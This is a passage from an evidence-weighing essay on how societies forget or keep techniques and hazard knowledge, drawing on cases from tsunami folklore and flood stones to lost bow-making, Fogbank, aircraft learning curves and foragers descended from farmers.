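The comparison with other regions is also weak. The rest of the Czech Republic was meant to serve as a control, but new settlements there moved uphill after the same floods, and by more than those in the Vltava basin. Fanta and colleagues reply that many of the floods struck much of central Europe, which is plausible but leaves them without an unflooded comparison group. Still, an unrelated cause would be unlikely to produce the same move uphill and back down around seven floods spread over seven centuries. The study is good evidence that floods changed where people built for about a generation, but weaker evidence that people then forgot the floods.

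People may also have remembered that floods were dangerous without knowing how far the water had come. Marks on walls can preserve that detail. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* describes 16 floods in two years and finds that only one, the Magdalena Flood, survived in public memory. This is possibly because German towns put up many flood marks and plaques after it, whereas nobody marked the Candlemas Flood in Prague.

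### Simeulue

The best-known case of a tradition saving people from a disaster comes from Simeulue, an Indonesian island less than 100 km off Sumatra. A tsunami struck the island in 1907 and, by local tradition, killed up to 70% of its people. Islanders called such a wave *smong* and told their children to run to the hills after a strong earthquake. On 26 December 2004, one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded began close to the island. The tsunami that followed killed nearly a quarter of a million people around the Indian Ocean, according to *On Simeulue Island in Indonesia folk knowledge helped people escape 2004 tsunami* (Goldstein, 2024).

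The 2004 tsunami killed seven of Simeulue's 78,128 people, by the local government's count. *Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports that a wave 10 to 15 metres high reached the northern village of Langi only eight minutes after the shaking ended. It destroyed the houses down to their foundations, but none of the roughly 800 villagers died. Every survivor the researchers interviewed on the island knew about the 1907 tsunami and what to do.

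Jantang, on the Sumatran mainland, had about 10,000 people, and the earthquake gave them about 20 minutes' warning of the tsunami. By some reports, well over half of them died. The four survivors McAdoo and colleagues spoke to there had not connected an earthquake with danger from the sea.

The two places differed in more than what people knew about tsunamis. Government troops and separatist rebels had been fighting around Jantang, and many people mistook the roar of the wave for gunfire and stayed indoors, as they usually did. Even those who recognised the danger might have hesitated to flee into hills where rebels were known to hide. Simeulue had largely escaped the war, and its people had high ground close by. Still, Langi had less than half as much time to escape as Jantang and lost nobody, which is hard to explain unless people knew to leave at once.

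How islanders passed the warning on is less certain. Sutton, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining a Transformative Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*, credit grandmothers who told and sang tsunami stories for over a hundred years. But a local artist quoted in The Conversation's *From pop songs to baby names* (2024) says people put the story into *nandong*, the island's traditional song, only after 2004. There is better evidence for the spoken story. In The World's *Some people on Indonesia's Simeulue island relied on folklore* (2024), a 72-year-old man recalls hearing it from his father at bedtime.

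The islanders' story merged two separate earthquakes of 1907 into one, according to the Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives*. The error did no harm, because the instruction to run uphill stayed the same. A technique this simple, unlike sewing a fitted cloak, can survive a lot of inaccurate copying.

Simeulue had two other advantages. Strong earthquakes sent people uphill every two or three years, usually with no tsunami afterwards, so they practised the response far more often than they needed it. Running uphill also disrupts a family's life for only a few hours or days, whereas living there is a daily burden. This may be why Simeulue's warning still worked after 97 years, while Czech settlers went back to the rivers within fifty.

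### The tsunami stones of Japan

People on the Sanriku coast of north-eastern Japan have had to decide where to live and when to flee because of tsunamis, which killed about 22,000 people there in 1896 and 3,000 in 1933. *Transition of Housing Location in the Damaged Coastal Areas* (Murao and Isoyama, 2012) describes how many villages moved uphill after the 1896 tsunami and then came back, partly because the new sites were far from the boats and short of drinking water. Staying uphill limited the damage to buildings, which was far lower in 1933 than in 1896 in seven of the eight relocated districts with usable records.

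After 1933 the government moved many more villages, and again people gradually returned. Murao and Isoyama used aerial photographs to count houses on the land damaged in 1933. In six districts that had moved uphill, the number of such houses rose from 120 in 1948 to 355 in 1977 and 497 in 2010.

Murao and Isoyama interviewed 100 households in December 2010 and January 2011, weeks before the next great tsunami. Of 27 newcomers to the coastal land, 19 said they had known of the danger when they chose the site, and 11 of those had taken the sea walls into account. Others had inherited land by the shore or wanted a more convenient home.

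Survivors of these tsunamis also put up stones, some to mourn the dead and others to warn the living. The most famous, at Aneyoshi, reads "Do not build any homes below this point" (translation from Long Now's *Centuries old tsunami warnings carved in stone*). Metoki (2026), in *A Study of Modern Tsunami Monuments Located in Iwate Prefecture*, reports that villagers obeyed it for about 80 years and that their settlement escaped devastation in 2011. The stone marked an exact limit for building, which Czech villagers may have lacked. Children there also learned about the stones at school, so the villagers did not rely on the inscription alone for the warning.

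Elsewhere few people paid the stones much attention. A survey in the city of Rikuzentakata, reported in *Awareness and Recognition for Tsunami Monument* (Sato, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2017), found that 35% of respondents had known of the local monuments before 2011. Fewer than 40% of those, or under 14% of all respondents, knew what was written on them. *The Effect of Tsunami Monument on People's Disaster Awareness*, by Saito and Hiroi, found that monuments also seldom prompted people to act in the region exposed to Nankai earthquakes, further south-west.

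Talk at home seems to have mattered more than the stones. Sato and Imamura (2020), in *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, asked survivors in Rikuzentakata whether they had evacuated. The odds of having evacuated were about 2.6 times as high among those who had known about the 1933 tsunami, and about twice as high among those whose families often discussed disasters. Knowing about the stones made no measurable difference. In neighbouring Kesennuma, knowledge of past tsunamis was not associated with leaving sooner. Both surveys covered only survivors, so if people who knew nothing about past tsunamis stayed at home and drowned, the results understate how much the knowledge helped.

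The same surveys give a rough idea of how far back family memory reached. People had heard about the 1933 tsunami mostly from their parents, but about the 1896 one mostly from newspapers, books and television.

Sugimoto, in *Does it show less number of disaster memorial monuments in Noto Peninsula*, compares the more than 300 monuments in the Tohoku region with the roughly 17,000 victims there in 2011. These figures are weak evidence of whether the stones work, since people put them up where tsunamis strike. Boret and Shibayama (2017), in *Learning from Earthquake Memorials*, answer critics of the stones by arguing that a monument helps only when people also tell its story, hold ceremonies and teach children. Aneyoshi and Yoshihama both fit that view. In Yoshihama, builders laid a road over a tsunami stone in 1961, but The Paris Review describes three residents discussing the buried stone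 on the morning of the 2011 tsunami.

No one yet knows whether stones can preserve a warning for many centuries in this region. Metoki knows of no tsunami monument in Aomori, Iwate or Miyagi that certainly predates the modern era, although Iwate alone has more than 250. He also warns that misplaced trust in such traditions can lead to deaths. A larger wave can pass the line that marks how far an earlier one came.

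### Famine, stories and ritual

Rituals may preserve knowledge better than stories. Minc (1986), in *Scarcity and Survival*, argued that folktales take little effort to tell and are easy to recall when needed, but change with retelling. Rituals take more time and resources, but people must perform them and believe they will fail unless done correctly. She therefore expected stories to hold advice for ordinary lean seasons, and rituals for crises that come less than once in a generation.

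She tested this on two peoples of northern Alaska, the Tareumiut, who hunted whales on the coast, and the Nunamiut, who hunted caribou inland. Either animal could become scarce across a whole region for years. The remedy was to move to the other people's country and live on what they hunted, which required knowing what was there and having friends who would take the newcomers in.

Minc analysed 54 myths and folktales. The folktales mostly taught people to share food and look after relatives, which helps when food runs short in spring. The myths were more often about regional disasters. In one, the creator of the Nunamiut walks to the coast to arrange trade and tells every family to find a partner in each neighbouring group. Another describes a time in the past when ice filled the valleys and only people who could hunt sea animals survived.

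In their rituals, hunters kept the products of land and sea apart while preparing for the hunt, but rubbed blubber on the hooves of a dead caribou, as if it craved food from the sea. People believed that each land animal had a double in the water. Wolves that starved on land became killer whales, and caribou could leap into the sea and swim away as humpbacks. Minc reads this as a lesson that people should also change their way of life when the hunting fails, although the rituals contain no mention of famine.

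The reading is ingenious, but she does not show that any hungry family drew this lesson from the blubber. The evidence for the tales is better, because an earlier anthropologist reported that people recited them in a crisis to decide what to do.

Minc's count of themes is less reliable than it looks. Myths referred to strategies for long regional crises 18 times, compared with about eight expected if they had treated all the themes equally. But 14 of the 18 references described the resources of other regions, and all 14 came from only four myths. She also admits that she did not search systematically for advice that would make a famine worse, and some of the folktales may contain it. About three in ten taught suspicion of strangers, often through a man who kills every traveller he meets. Such suspicion is sensible in a normal year, but it could discourage a starving family from travelling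 to another people's country.

### The traditions nobody hears about

Researchers went to Simeulue because so few people had died there, which is another case of survivorship bias. Suppose a hundred coastal villages had old stories about the sea, and only five of the stories told people to run uphill. After a tsunami, those five stories would be famous, while many of the people who knew the other ninety-five would be dead.

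A fair test would record what people know before the disaster and then see who survives. Murao and Isoyama came close to this by accident. They interviewed people who knew of the danger and lived beside the sea anyway, which counts against the idea that folk memory keeps people safe.

The same caution applies to famine traditions. On St Lawrence Island, in the Bering Sea, famine and epidemic killed at least 1,000 people between 1878 and 1880 and left only two villages. In *The St. Lawrence Island Famine and Epidemic, 1878–80*, Crowell and Oozevaseuk record that the island's Yupik people still tell of the extreme weather, the failed hunting and the disease. Their ancestors may have had good advice for hungry years too. But moving to another people's country is much harder from an island, and knowing where to find food would not have stopped the epidemic.

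## Techniques that are given up or replaced

When people have a good substitute for an everyday technique, they can all stop practising it. People who buy guns stop making bows, and as long as they can get powder, they are no worse off. This is passive forgetting, and most of it does no harm. It becomes dangerous when people come to depend on the substitute, because their numbers grow or they change how and where they live, and those who knew the old technique die. If the substitute then fails, nobody alive has the skill they need.

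Suppose hunters in a valley can feed 300 people with bows and 400 with guns, and the population grows to 400 after guns arrive. If the powder runs out while people can still make bows, the valley has 100 people too many. If they have forgotten how to make bows, and can feed only 120 with snares and spears, it has 280 too many.

The damage also depends on how long the substitute lasts. Someone who learned to make bows at 20 may live to 70, so there may still be someone to teach the technique up to fifty years after the last pupil learned it. A substitute that fails within that time does less harm than one that fails after a century, when no one who learned the technique is left to teach it.

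### What the Dorset gave up

Conditions can change in the same way without a new tool arriving. The Dorset, the Arctic people whose gouged holes misled Jenness, emerged about 2,800 years ago and lasted until 600 or 700 years ago, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Dorset Culture*. Their predecessors had bows, drills and some dogs, but the Dorset had almost none of these and pulled their sleds by hand. They still hunted caribou, but without bows they had to get very close. In some places they built long stone fences to steer the herd towards waiting hunters.

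Climate is at most a partial explanation. The Arctic grew colder around the time the Dorset emerged, and people seem to have spent more time hunting on the sea ice. Snow knives for building snow houses and spikes for walking on ice became more common. A hunter waiting at a seal's breathing hole needs a harpoon, so bows may have mattered less. But when the climate warmed again, the Dorset kept their snow knives and never took the bow back up, although caribou remained worth hunting. A colder climate also doesn't explain why they stopped drilling holes.

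Another possibility is a population crash. People abandoned many parts of the eastern Arctic around 600 BC, and a famine would explain the missing dogs well, since hungry people stop feeding their dogs and may eat them. Some earlier dog bones have butchery marks. A crash explains the loss of the bow less well. Bow-making was probably not limited to a few specialists, so bow-makers would have had to die out across a huge area. Survivors could also have found old tools lying on the ground, because soil builds up slowly in the Arctic.

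The archaeologist Robert McGhee suggested that the Dorset gave up the drill on purpose, perhaps because they connected its spinning with the winds that brought storms. If they spun their drills with a small bow, the same fear could have turned them against bows. Holly finds deliberate rejection more plausible than accidental loss, because an idea is more likely to spread among scattered camps than every expert is to die. The Dorset also made far more carvings and shamans' equipment than earlier people, so their beliefs may well have changed, but there is no evidence that they feared drills. The three losses may have had different causes. Famine is the likeliest for the dogs and sea ice for the bow, but nobody has a good explanation for the drill.

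Whatever the reasons, the Dorset could live without these things. They spread as far as Newfoundland and the High Arctic and built larger houses than their predecessors. Without bows, they may have had fewer options in a bad year, but they lasted about two thousand years.

Then the Thule, ancestors of today's Inuit, arrived from Alaska and replaced the Dorset (Friesen 2019, *Radiocarbon Evidence for Fourteenth-Century Dorset Occupation in the Eastern North American Arctic*). Howse and Friesen list the Thule's advantages, including bows that worked better than Dorset lances against land animals, dogsleds, large skin boats and more varied fishing gear. This looks like step 3 of the original argument, in which people who kept a technique take over from people who lost it. But the replacement came only after some eighty generations, and the bow was only one of several advantages. Even if the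 lack of bows were the whole reason, one replacement in eighty generations would suggest an extra risk of only about 1% per generation.

### Clothing and the road to Tierra del Fuego

People can also lose a technique by travelling through places where they have no use for it. The first Americans came from the far north, where they presumably wore tailored clothing, cut and sewn to fit the body. In 2018 the archaeologist Raven Garvey argued that their descendants forgot how to make it while passing through the tropics. On her account, the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern end of the continent, were too few and too isolated to reinvent it, and had poor health and fewer children as a result.

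The argument that people forgot how to make warm clothes while crossing the tropics requires a slow journey. Archaeology's *Surviving a Windswept Land* puts the route from the Bering Strait to northern Patagonia at 10,000 miles and cites an estimate that people could have covered it in about 200 years. At 50 miles a year, they would have crossed some 4,000 miles of tropics in 80 years, and an old woman on the far side could have learned to sew from a mother who had worn furs. Garvey takes the scarcity of clothing in parts of Patagonia as evidence that people came much more slowly. That is reasonable, but the reasoning is circular if the slow journey is also the only reason to think people forgot how to make clothes on the way. Supporting both claims would take separate evidence, such as dated campsites along the route. People who followed the Andes would also have met cold weather all the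 way down.

In *On to Patagonia*, a review of Garvey's book on the region, Winterhalder (2022) calls Garvey's answers "uncommon but well defended" and remarks that explanations of migration seldom give tailored clothing so much importance. An older argument held that people lost snowshoes in the tropics too, then reinvented them in the snowy interior of Tierra del Fuego. That would make reinvention look easier than Garvey supposes.

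Henrich cites the Yahgan and their neighbours as people with good cold-weather gear, whereas Garvey cites the Yahgan as people without it. The two descriptions are less contradictory than they sound. Yahgan women sewed otter skins together into capes, but the Yahgan had no clothing cut to fit closely enough to keep out the wind.

They lived there without it for a very long time. Hakai Magazine's *The Yaghan Rise Again* notes that the islands have been their home for much of the past 8,000 years, and they still live there. Their bodies may have made up for some of what their clothes lacked. *Bone density and genomic analysis unfold cold adaptation mechanisms of ancient inhabitants* (2021) describes the Fuegians as an exemplary case of adaptation to cold, in which heat-producing brown fat plays a crucial role. People could therefore live in Tierra del Fuego without tailored clothing, although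 more might have lived there with it.

### Guns in place of bows

The Inuinnait, an Inuit people of the central Canadian Arctic, gave up the bow in the first half of the twentieth century. Their bow, the *ihualik*, suited a country without trees. Nunavut News' *Kitikmeot Heritage Society visits Smithsonian Museum in Washington, D.C.* describes how makers joined three short pieces of wood, antler or muskox horn with caribou blood and braided sinew. A photograph from 1916 shows a man shooting one. Mabel Etegik, born in 1943, never saw one intact, because her father already had a gun. She remembers only the braided sinew and her brother's toy bow, made from a caribou rib.

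Etegik and four others from the society flew to Washington to study old bows in museums, hoping to make a new one. Coline Lemaitre, a French researcher and archer, is testing the design on a computer. Many of the words connected with the bow have disappeared too, so even a good description in the Inuinnait's language might now be hard to follow. But rifles work well, and nobody needs an *ihualik* to get food as long as ammunition keeps arriving from the south.

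York Fort, a trading post on Hudson Bay, opened in 1682, and people for hundreds of miles around came to rely on its guns. In the early 1700s, war in Europe kept French supply ships away, and for four years the French traders there had no powder to sell. Maurice (1969), in *Demographic influences at York Fort, 1714-1716*, draws on an account by their commander, Jérémie, according to which local people had lost the use of the bow and many died of hunger.

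The English took over the post in 1714, and the next year their own supply ship did not arrive. Their governor, James Knight, wrote that the Assiniboine, who lived further inland, had "lost the use of there Bows & Arrows by haveing Guns so long". When they had no gunpowder, their enemies killed more than a hundred of them.

This case comes as close as any on record to the whole dangerous sequence, but these peoples probably forgot less than Knight thought. A man of 60 in 1714 would have been 28 when the post opened. Unless guns had reached these peoples much earlier by other routes, many older men must have grown up with bows. They may have been out of practice and had few good bows ready to use, but they could have taught others.

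The trade also caused some of the hunger. One party that came to the fort in 1716 had travelled for 28 days and faced a three-month journey home, so they had given up a summer's hunting for goods the fort did not have. Knight had a reason to stress the danger, since he wanted the company to send powder every year. His reports still deserve some weight. Payne (2019), in *Arthur J. Ray (ed.), Life and Death by the Frozen Sea*, a review of the published journals, notes the extraordinary effort Knight put into learning about the peoples who came to trade.

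Bohr (2005), in *Aboriginal Archery and European Firearms on the Northern Great Plains*, found that people in the Subarctic kept using bows for birds and small game well into the twentieth century. Guns replaced bows only gradually, and mainly for big game and fighting. Louis Bird, a Swampy Cree elder who had collected his people's traditions for over thirty years, knew a good deal about bows, but nobody had asked him about them because it was so commonly believed that they had quickly disappeared.

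Carlos and Lewis, in *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, also reject the idea that the trade made people helpless. They describe trade between equal partners, and hunters who lived better than most workers in Europe. But people who lived well on average could still face disaster in a year without powder. The Assiniboine needed guns partly because their neighbours had them. Bows had been enough while everyone fought with bows, but powder became essential to defence because going back to bows would not have kept anyone safe from an enemy with guns.

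### Pottery after Roman rule

People can come to depend on a market much as the Assiniboine depended on powder. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins writes that even modest households in the Roman empire had well-made pots, which specialists produced in bulk and merchants carried long distances. When Roman rule in Britain ended in the early fifth century, the industry there collapsed. Potters stopped using the wheel, and their hand-shaped pots were often crumbly and impractical. Ward-Perkins judges that Britain's economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came.

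His explanation is that people who buy from specialists stop making things for themselves. This works well in stable times, but if trade fails, they cannot simply return to their ancestors' methods, because nobody has kept up the skills. Potters in eastern England started using the wheel again only around 700, in a slow form.

The loss of customers probably mattered at least as much as the loss of skill. Potters around Poole Harbour, on the south coast, made cooking pots by hand throughout the Roman period and sold them across the province, but their industry ended too. A wheel is worth having only if a potter can sell many pots, so once people were too poor to buy them, even an expert had little reason to keep a wheel or train an apprentice.

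Britain went without the potter's wheel for more than two centuries, but potters across the Channel continued to use it, so the technique was never in danger of disappearing from Europe. Nobody's survival depended on the wheel, because people can cook in a crude pot and keep food in wooden or leather containers.

### Fogbank and tacit knowledge

Even a modern organisation can lose a technique. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. It needed more of a material code-named Fogbank, which its plants had last produced in the 1980s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired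 or left. The production facilities were gone, except for a small pilot plant.

The agency recognised the risk from the start. It considered a cheaper and simpler material, but dropped the idea partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet GAO noted that the agency, in its own review of an earlier warhead programme, had warned against assuming that it could make something again because it had made it before. The new plant opened about a year late, and in 2007 the final batches had problems. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

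The production problems cost $69 million: $22 million to solve them, $23 million to develop an alternative material, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay. The total was about 2% of the programme's estimated cost.

People disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. A spokesman denied in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* that the agency had lost crucial skills. The audit found that the agency had lost the knowledge, but that better management might have avoided the delay and the extra cost. An organisation can set aside time to relearn a technique if it knows the knowledge is gone. Fogbank was not essential to anyone's survival in the meantime, because the navy kept its old warheads in service.

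MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that documents could not preserve everything nuclear weapons work requires. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains their distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can copy it without meeting. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be, so it has to pass from person to person.

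MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on designers' recollections. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and building them again would partly require reinvention. They made the case to a wider public in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Ritchie (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*.

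Fogbank gives their argument only limited support. The agency had kept few records, so its difficulties don't show whether good records would have been enough. It also had large advantages over the original inventors, because it knew that the material could be made and what the material had to do.

### An aircraft factory's experience

Aircraft production is a better test of what documents can preserve, because a manufacturer has detailed plans and seldom changes its methods once production starts. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners produced between 1970 and 1984. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, even though Lockheed had more experience of building the plane.

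Benkard explained this by treating experience as a stock that wears away. If E is the stock, q is the number of planes built in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next, then:

E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + q(last month)

He estimated that the factory kept about 96% of its experience from one month to the next (δ ≈ 0.96). At that rate, 61% would be left after a year and half after 17 months. He also estimated that doubling the stock of experience cut the labour for a plane by 35–40%. Losing half the experience in a 17-month stoppage would therefore raise the labour for the next plane by roughly 54–67%. After a five-year stoppage, if the same rates held, the next plane would take about five times as much labour as before.

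Benkard attributes the loss mainly to workers leaving or changing jobs. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and it often couldn't get the same people back. Under the union's seniority rules, filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Part of the rise in hours came from a new version of the plane, which shared only about 70% of its tasks with the old one. He also tested other explanations, including a strike in 1977, but they fitted the figures much less well.

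Lockheed lost the ease that comes with practice, though it never forgot how to build a TriStar. Nobody's life depended on how quickly it built them. The study covers a single aircraft, and other kinds of work may suffer less from a break. But it suggests that people can keep a complete set of instructions and still lose much of their ability to follow them efficiently.

Written records preserve what somebody noticed and could put into words, such as the materials, measurements and order of the steps. They leave out whatever the writer thought too obvious to mention or never realised was important. Similarly, Lemaitre can measure the shape of an old bow in a museum, but she has to work out for herself how its maker judged the tension of the sinew. Filling such gaps takes time and practice. The nuclear agency could wait a year because it had money and a stock of old warheads. Hunters who ran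 out of powder at the start of winter could not have waited that long, even with a perfect manual for making bows.

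## Would farming survive the collapse of a civilisation?

Most people in rich countries could not grow a year's food, just as the Assiniboine could not make gunpowder. If trade and industry collapsed everywhere, they would need farming skills that their great-grandparents may have had but that nobody taught them.

### How many people depend on farming

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) cites rough estimates of how many people the Earth could feed by different means. The last column of the table divides these estimates by the Earth's roughly 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land.

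| Way of getting food | People the Earth could feed | People per 100 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging with the simplest tools | about 10 million | 8 |
| Subsistence farming | up to 3 billion | 2,300 |
| Today's farming and trade | about 8 billion now | 6,200 |

Foraging could feed only about one in 800 of the people alive today, so the present population depends on farming. But some people could live without it. The estimate assumes that foragers lack even handaxes and control of fire. People with steel knives and fish-hooks should do better, although they would have less game and less wild land than their remote ancestors did.

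Because people without farming can forage, selection against losing it is weaker than the table suggests, by an amount that depends on how much empty land there is. At the density in the table, a village of 1,000 subsistence farmers uses about 43 square kilometres, which would feed three foragers. A band of 100 foragers would need about 1,300 square kilometres, the land of thirty such villages. In a fully settled region, villagers who forgot how to farm would have to beg, steal, leave or starve, and their neighbours would soon take over the fields. In a forest with few people, or a country emptied by an epidemic, they might live by foraging for centuries.

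These are averages, and a coast with plenty of seals and shellfish can feed far more foragers than a desert. *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* (Oota, Pakendorf and colleagues, 2005) reports that Polynesian settlers gave up farming on the Chatham Islands and the South Island of New Zealand because tropical crops did poorly there and the sea was rich in food. People who relied on farming in such places would have gone hungry.

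### The Mlabri

Oota and colleagues studied the Mlabri, a few hundred people in the mountains of northern Thailand and Laos who until recently lived by hunting, gathering and some barter with villagers. A stretch of DNA that people inherit only from their mothers was identical in all 58 Mlabri they tested. No other known human population lacked variation there.

To find out how small a group could have produced this result, the researchers drew women at random from the recorded genetic variation of six other hill peoples, all farmers. When they drew from the Akha, two women had the same type in 24% of draws, but three did in less than 1%. The Mlabri therefore probably descend from no more than two or three unrelated women, and perhaps from only one. The genetic and linguistic evidence together date the founding to 500 to 1,000 years ago.

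This shows that the group began tiny, but not how its founders lived. Oota and colleagues inferred that the founders came from farmers because the Mlabri share their genetic types with farming peoples, whereas long-established foragers such as the !Kung of southern Africa differ clearly from the farmers around them. The Mlabri language is also closest to those of farming villages. The Tin Prai, one of these farming peoples, have a story that villagers expelled two children and sent them downriver on a raft, and that the children escaped into the forest and became the Mlabri.

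In *Comment on "Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group"* (2005), Waters thought it just as likely that the Mlabri were skilled foragers who began trading with settled peoples about 600 years ago. He pointed out that most highlanders in the region both farm and forage, and that the Mlabri are at one end of that range. He also objected that the six comparison peoples lived hundreds of kilometres away and had no known contact with the Mlabri. In *Authors' Reply* (2005), Stoneking, Pakendorf and Oota said that their data "only suggest" a return to foraging, and agreed that someone should test the neighbouring peoples.

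Kutanan, Kampuansai and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting maternal and paternal genetic variation of hunter-gatherer groups in Thailand*, traced the Mlabri to one maternal and two paternal lines. The paternal lines were closest to the Khmu and to the Htin, a people that includes the Tin Prai. The maternal line was closest to other farming groups in north-eastern Thailand. The samples were small, with only ten men, but the result resolves Waters's complaint about the comparison groups and makes descent from farmers the better explanation.

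Descent from farmers doesn't show that the Mlabri forgot how to farm, though. If the founders really were two children, they may have learned only part of it. Oota and colleagues suggest that the group may have been too small to farm. Na Nan (2009), in *Resource Contestation between Hunter-Gatherer and Farmer Societies*, asks whether small size is enough to explain the loss of the skills, which is a fair question because a single family can tend a garden. Some features of the Mlabri language seem to come from close contact with speakers of an unknown language. Those people may have been foragers who taught the founders how to live in the forest.

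The Mlabri have since learned to farm. Many have worked in the fields of their Hmong neighbours, and Na Nan reports that they now have the skills but no land, because their settlement lies between state forest and Hmong fields. Their lack of fields is therefore not evidence that they don't know how to farm.

### Foragers in the Amazon

The anthropologist William Balée argued that several foraging peoples of lowland South America descend from farmers who fled disease, slave-raiding and war. In his account of this "agricultural regression", they dropped one crop after another, keeping fast-growing ones such as maize longest. People on the run have good reason to give up crops, because a field ties them to a place where enemies can find them.

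His main evidence is linguistic. Peoples who speak Tupí-Guaraní languages have related words for crops, which suggests that their common ancestors grew them. Some of these peoples had such words but did not farm, including the Awá-Guajá of eastern Brazil, the Guajá whom Cormier reported could not make fire. In *Caught in the Web, but Still in the Past*, Forline (2016) considers other ways the Awá-Guajá could have learned the words. They raided the fields of neighbours who spoke related languages, and after 1973 they dealt with government agents who had worked among those neighbours. Some agents say they taught the Awá-Guajá the plant names and how to farm. The words are therefore decent evidence that the Awá-Guajá knew of crops, but much weaker evidence that their ancestors planted them.

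Diniz and Cangussu (2023), in *As lições do mel e as transformações entre modos de vida*, object to the word "regression" and prefer "advantageous loss". They follow the anthropologist Laura Rival in treating foraging as a way of life that people may choose. They consider Balée's reasoning circular if it takes the abandonment of farming as proof of colonial pressure, and they note that other peoples suffered extreme violence without giving up their crops.

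They support their view with a myth of the Ofaié, another Brazilian people, in which animals once grew honey in gardens. Many ate their share instead of replanting it, so their chief let the bees loose in the forest, where honey would be more varied and would last. The myth shows that people could imagine gathering as an improvement on gardening, but it is poor evidence of why the Awá-Guajá, a different people, had no gardens. Their documented history of flight and massacre is better evidence. That history doesn't rule out choice, since a family may sensibly choose to leave its fields because staying has become too dangerous.

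What happened when they settled makes it easier to judge whether they had forgotten how to farm or had only stopped. They learned to farm by helping government agents clear and plant fields. Heavy rain in 1989 flooded their manioc, and the agents had to buy flour to feed them until the next season. Crops now supply about 60% of their calories. If their ancestors had farmed, they had apparently lost most of the practical skill, but they recovered it within a generation because they had teachers and someone to feed them when a crop failed.

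It is also unclear how much such foragers depended on farming. The Awá-Guajá stole crops, and the Mlabri bartered for rice. Abandoned fields in the Amazon can keep yielding fruit and manioc, and the regrowth attracts game. Forline describes a long dispute over whether anyone can live in tropical forest without growing food or getting it from farmers. If no one can, these foragers resemble people who kept and borrowed fire but could not make it.

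Amazonian farmers may also have been unusually well prepared to live without farming. In *Antidomestication in the Amazon*, Carneiro da Cunha (2019) argues that they "avoided losing the ability to survive as foragers". Giving up farming might mean a few hard years for people with that ability, but someone who has only ever bought food would have no other way to get it.

### Cereals in Neolithic Britain

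Britons may once have given up growing grain. Farmers brought cereals to Britain in about 4000 BC, but Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argue that cultivation did not last. On their account, Britons lived largely from herding between 3300 and 1500 BC, while the population fell, probably because the climate had worsened. Cereals returned on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age.

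The evidence comes from hundreds of radiocarbon dates taken directly from crop remains and wild food plants. Direct dating matters because a charred grain can slip down into an older layer and make farming there look earlier than it was. But grain usually survives only if somebody burns it by accident, so grains could be scarce because people farmed less, or because they processed grain differently or away from the places that archaeologists have dug.

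In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, Bishop tested the claim of a general abandonment of farming against plant remains from Scotland, questioned whether it holds for all of the British Isles, and offered other explanations for the evidence. Stevens and Fuller later argued that people on the islands had responded to climate shocks differently from people on the mainland. This more modest claim is easier to believe.

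Whether Britons forgot how to grow cereals depends on whether cultivation stopped completely. If it did, both the skill and the seed would have had to come back from somewhere else. The gap of 1,800 years is about seventy generations, far too long for people to remember a technique nobody used, and seed grain would have died within a few years of the last harvest. If a few communities kept small fields, others could have learned from them when conditions improved. In either case, Britons still had their animals for food, so they lost at most the crop-growing half of farming.

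### Farming through past collapses

In better-known collapses, people went on farming while other skills disappeared. The palaces of Bronze Age Greece burned or emptied around 1200 BC, and Greeks stopped using Linear B, the script in which palace officials kept accounts. They did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet about four centuries later. The population fell in many regions, but the people who remained still grew grain and olives and kept sheep.

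Scholars recognise the handwriting of only a few dozen scribes on the tablets from the palace of Pylos, whereas nearly every household in the countryside could farm. When the palace burned down, the scribes lost their work because there were no more accounts to keep. Farmers no longer owed the palace grain, but they still had to grow food to eat.

Western Europe after Roman rule followed much the same course. Potters in Britain gave up the wheel, but the people who used their crude pots still cooked home-grown grain and meat. Farming did get worse in some ways. Ward-Perkins notes that cattle, which had grown larger under the Romans, became small again. A technique can survive but become much less productive, which can be deadly for a population that needs all of the former yield.

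The Maya case is harder to interpret. Between about 800 and 1000, people left most of the great cities in the southern lowlands, and rulers stopped putting up monuments dated in the Long Count, a calendar that counted days from a fixed date in the distant past. UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* asks whether the population fell mainly through hunger, disease and war or because people moved away for better opportunities. If they moved, they took their farming with them, and if they died, farming stopped in those places because nobody was left to do it. Forgetting is a poor explanation in either case, because Maya farmers elsewhere kept growing maize, as many still do.

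As far as anyone can tell, farming lasted in these societies because so many people practised it, not because better farmers replaced villages that forgot it. *How Worlds Collapse* draws lessons for the present from past societies, on the view that many mechanisms of collapse have been the same throughout history. The loss of specialists' skills may well be one of them. The survival of farming is a less certain guide to the present, because most people in those societies were farmers.

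### The case that farming would outlast a global catastrophe

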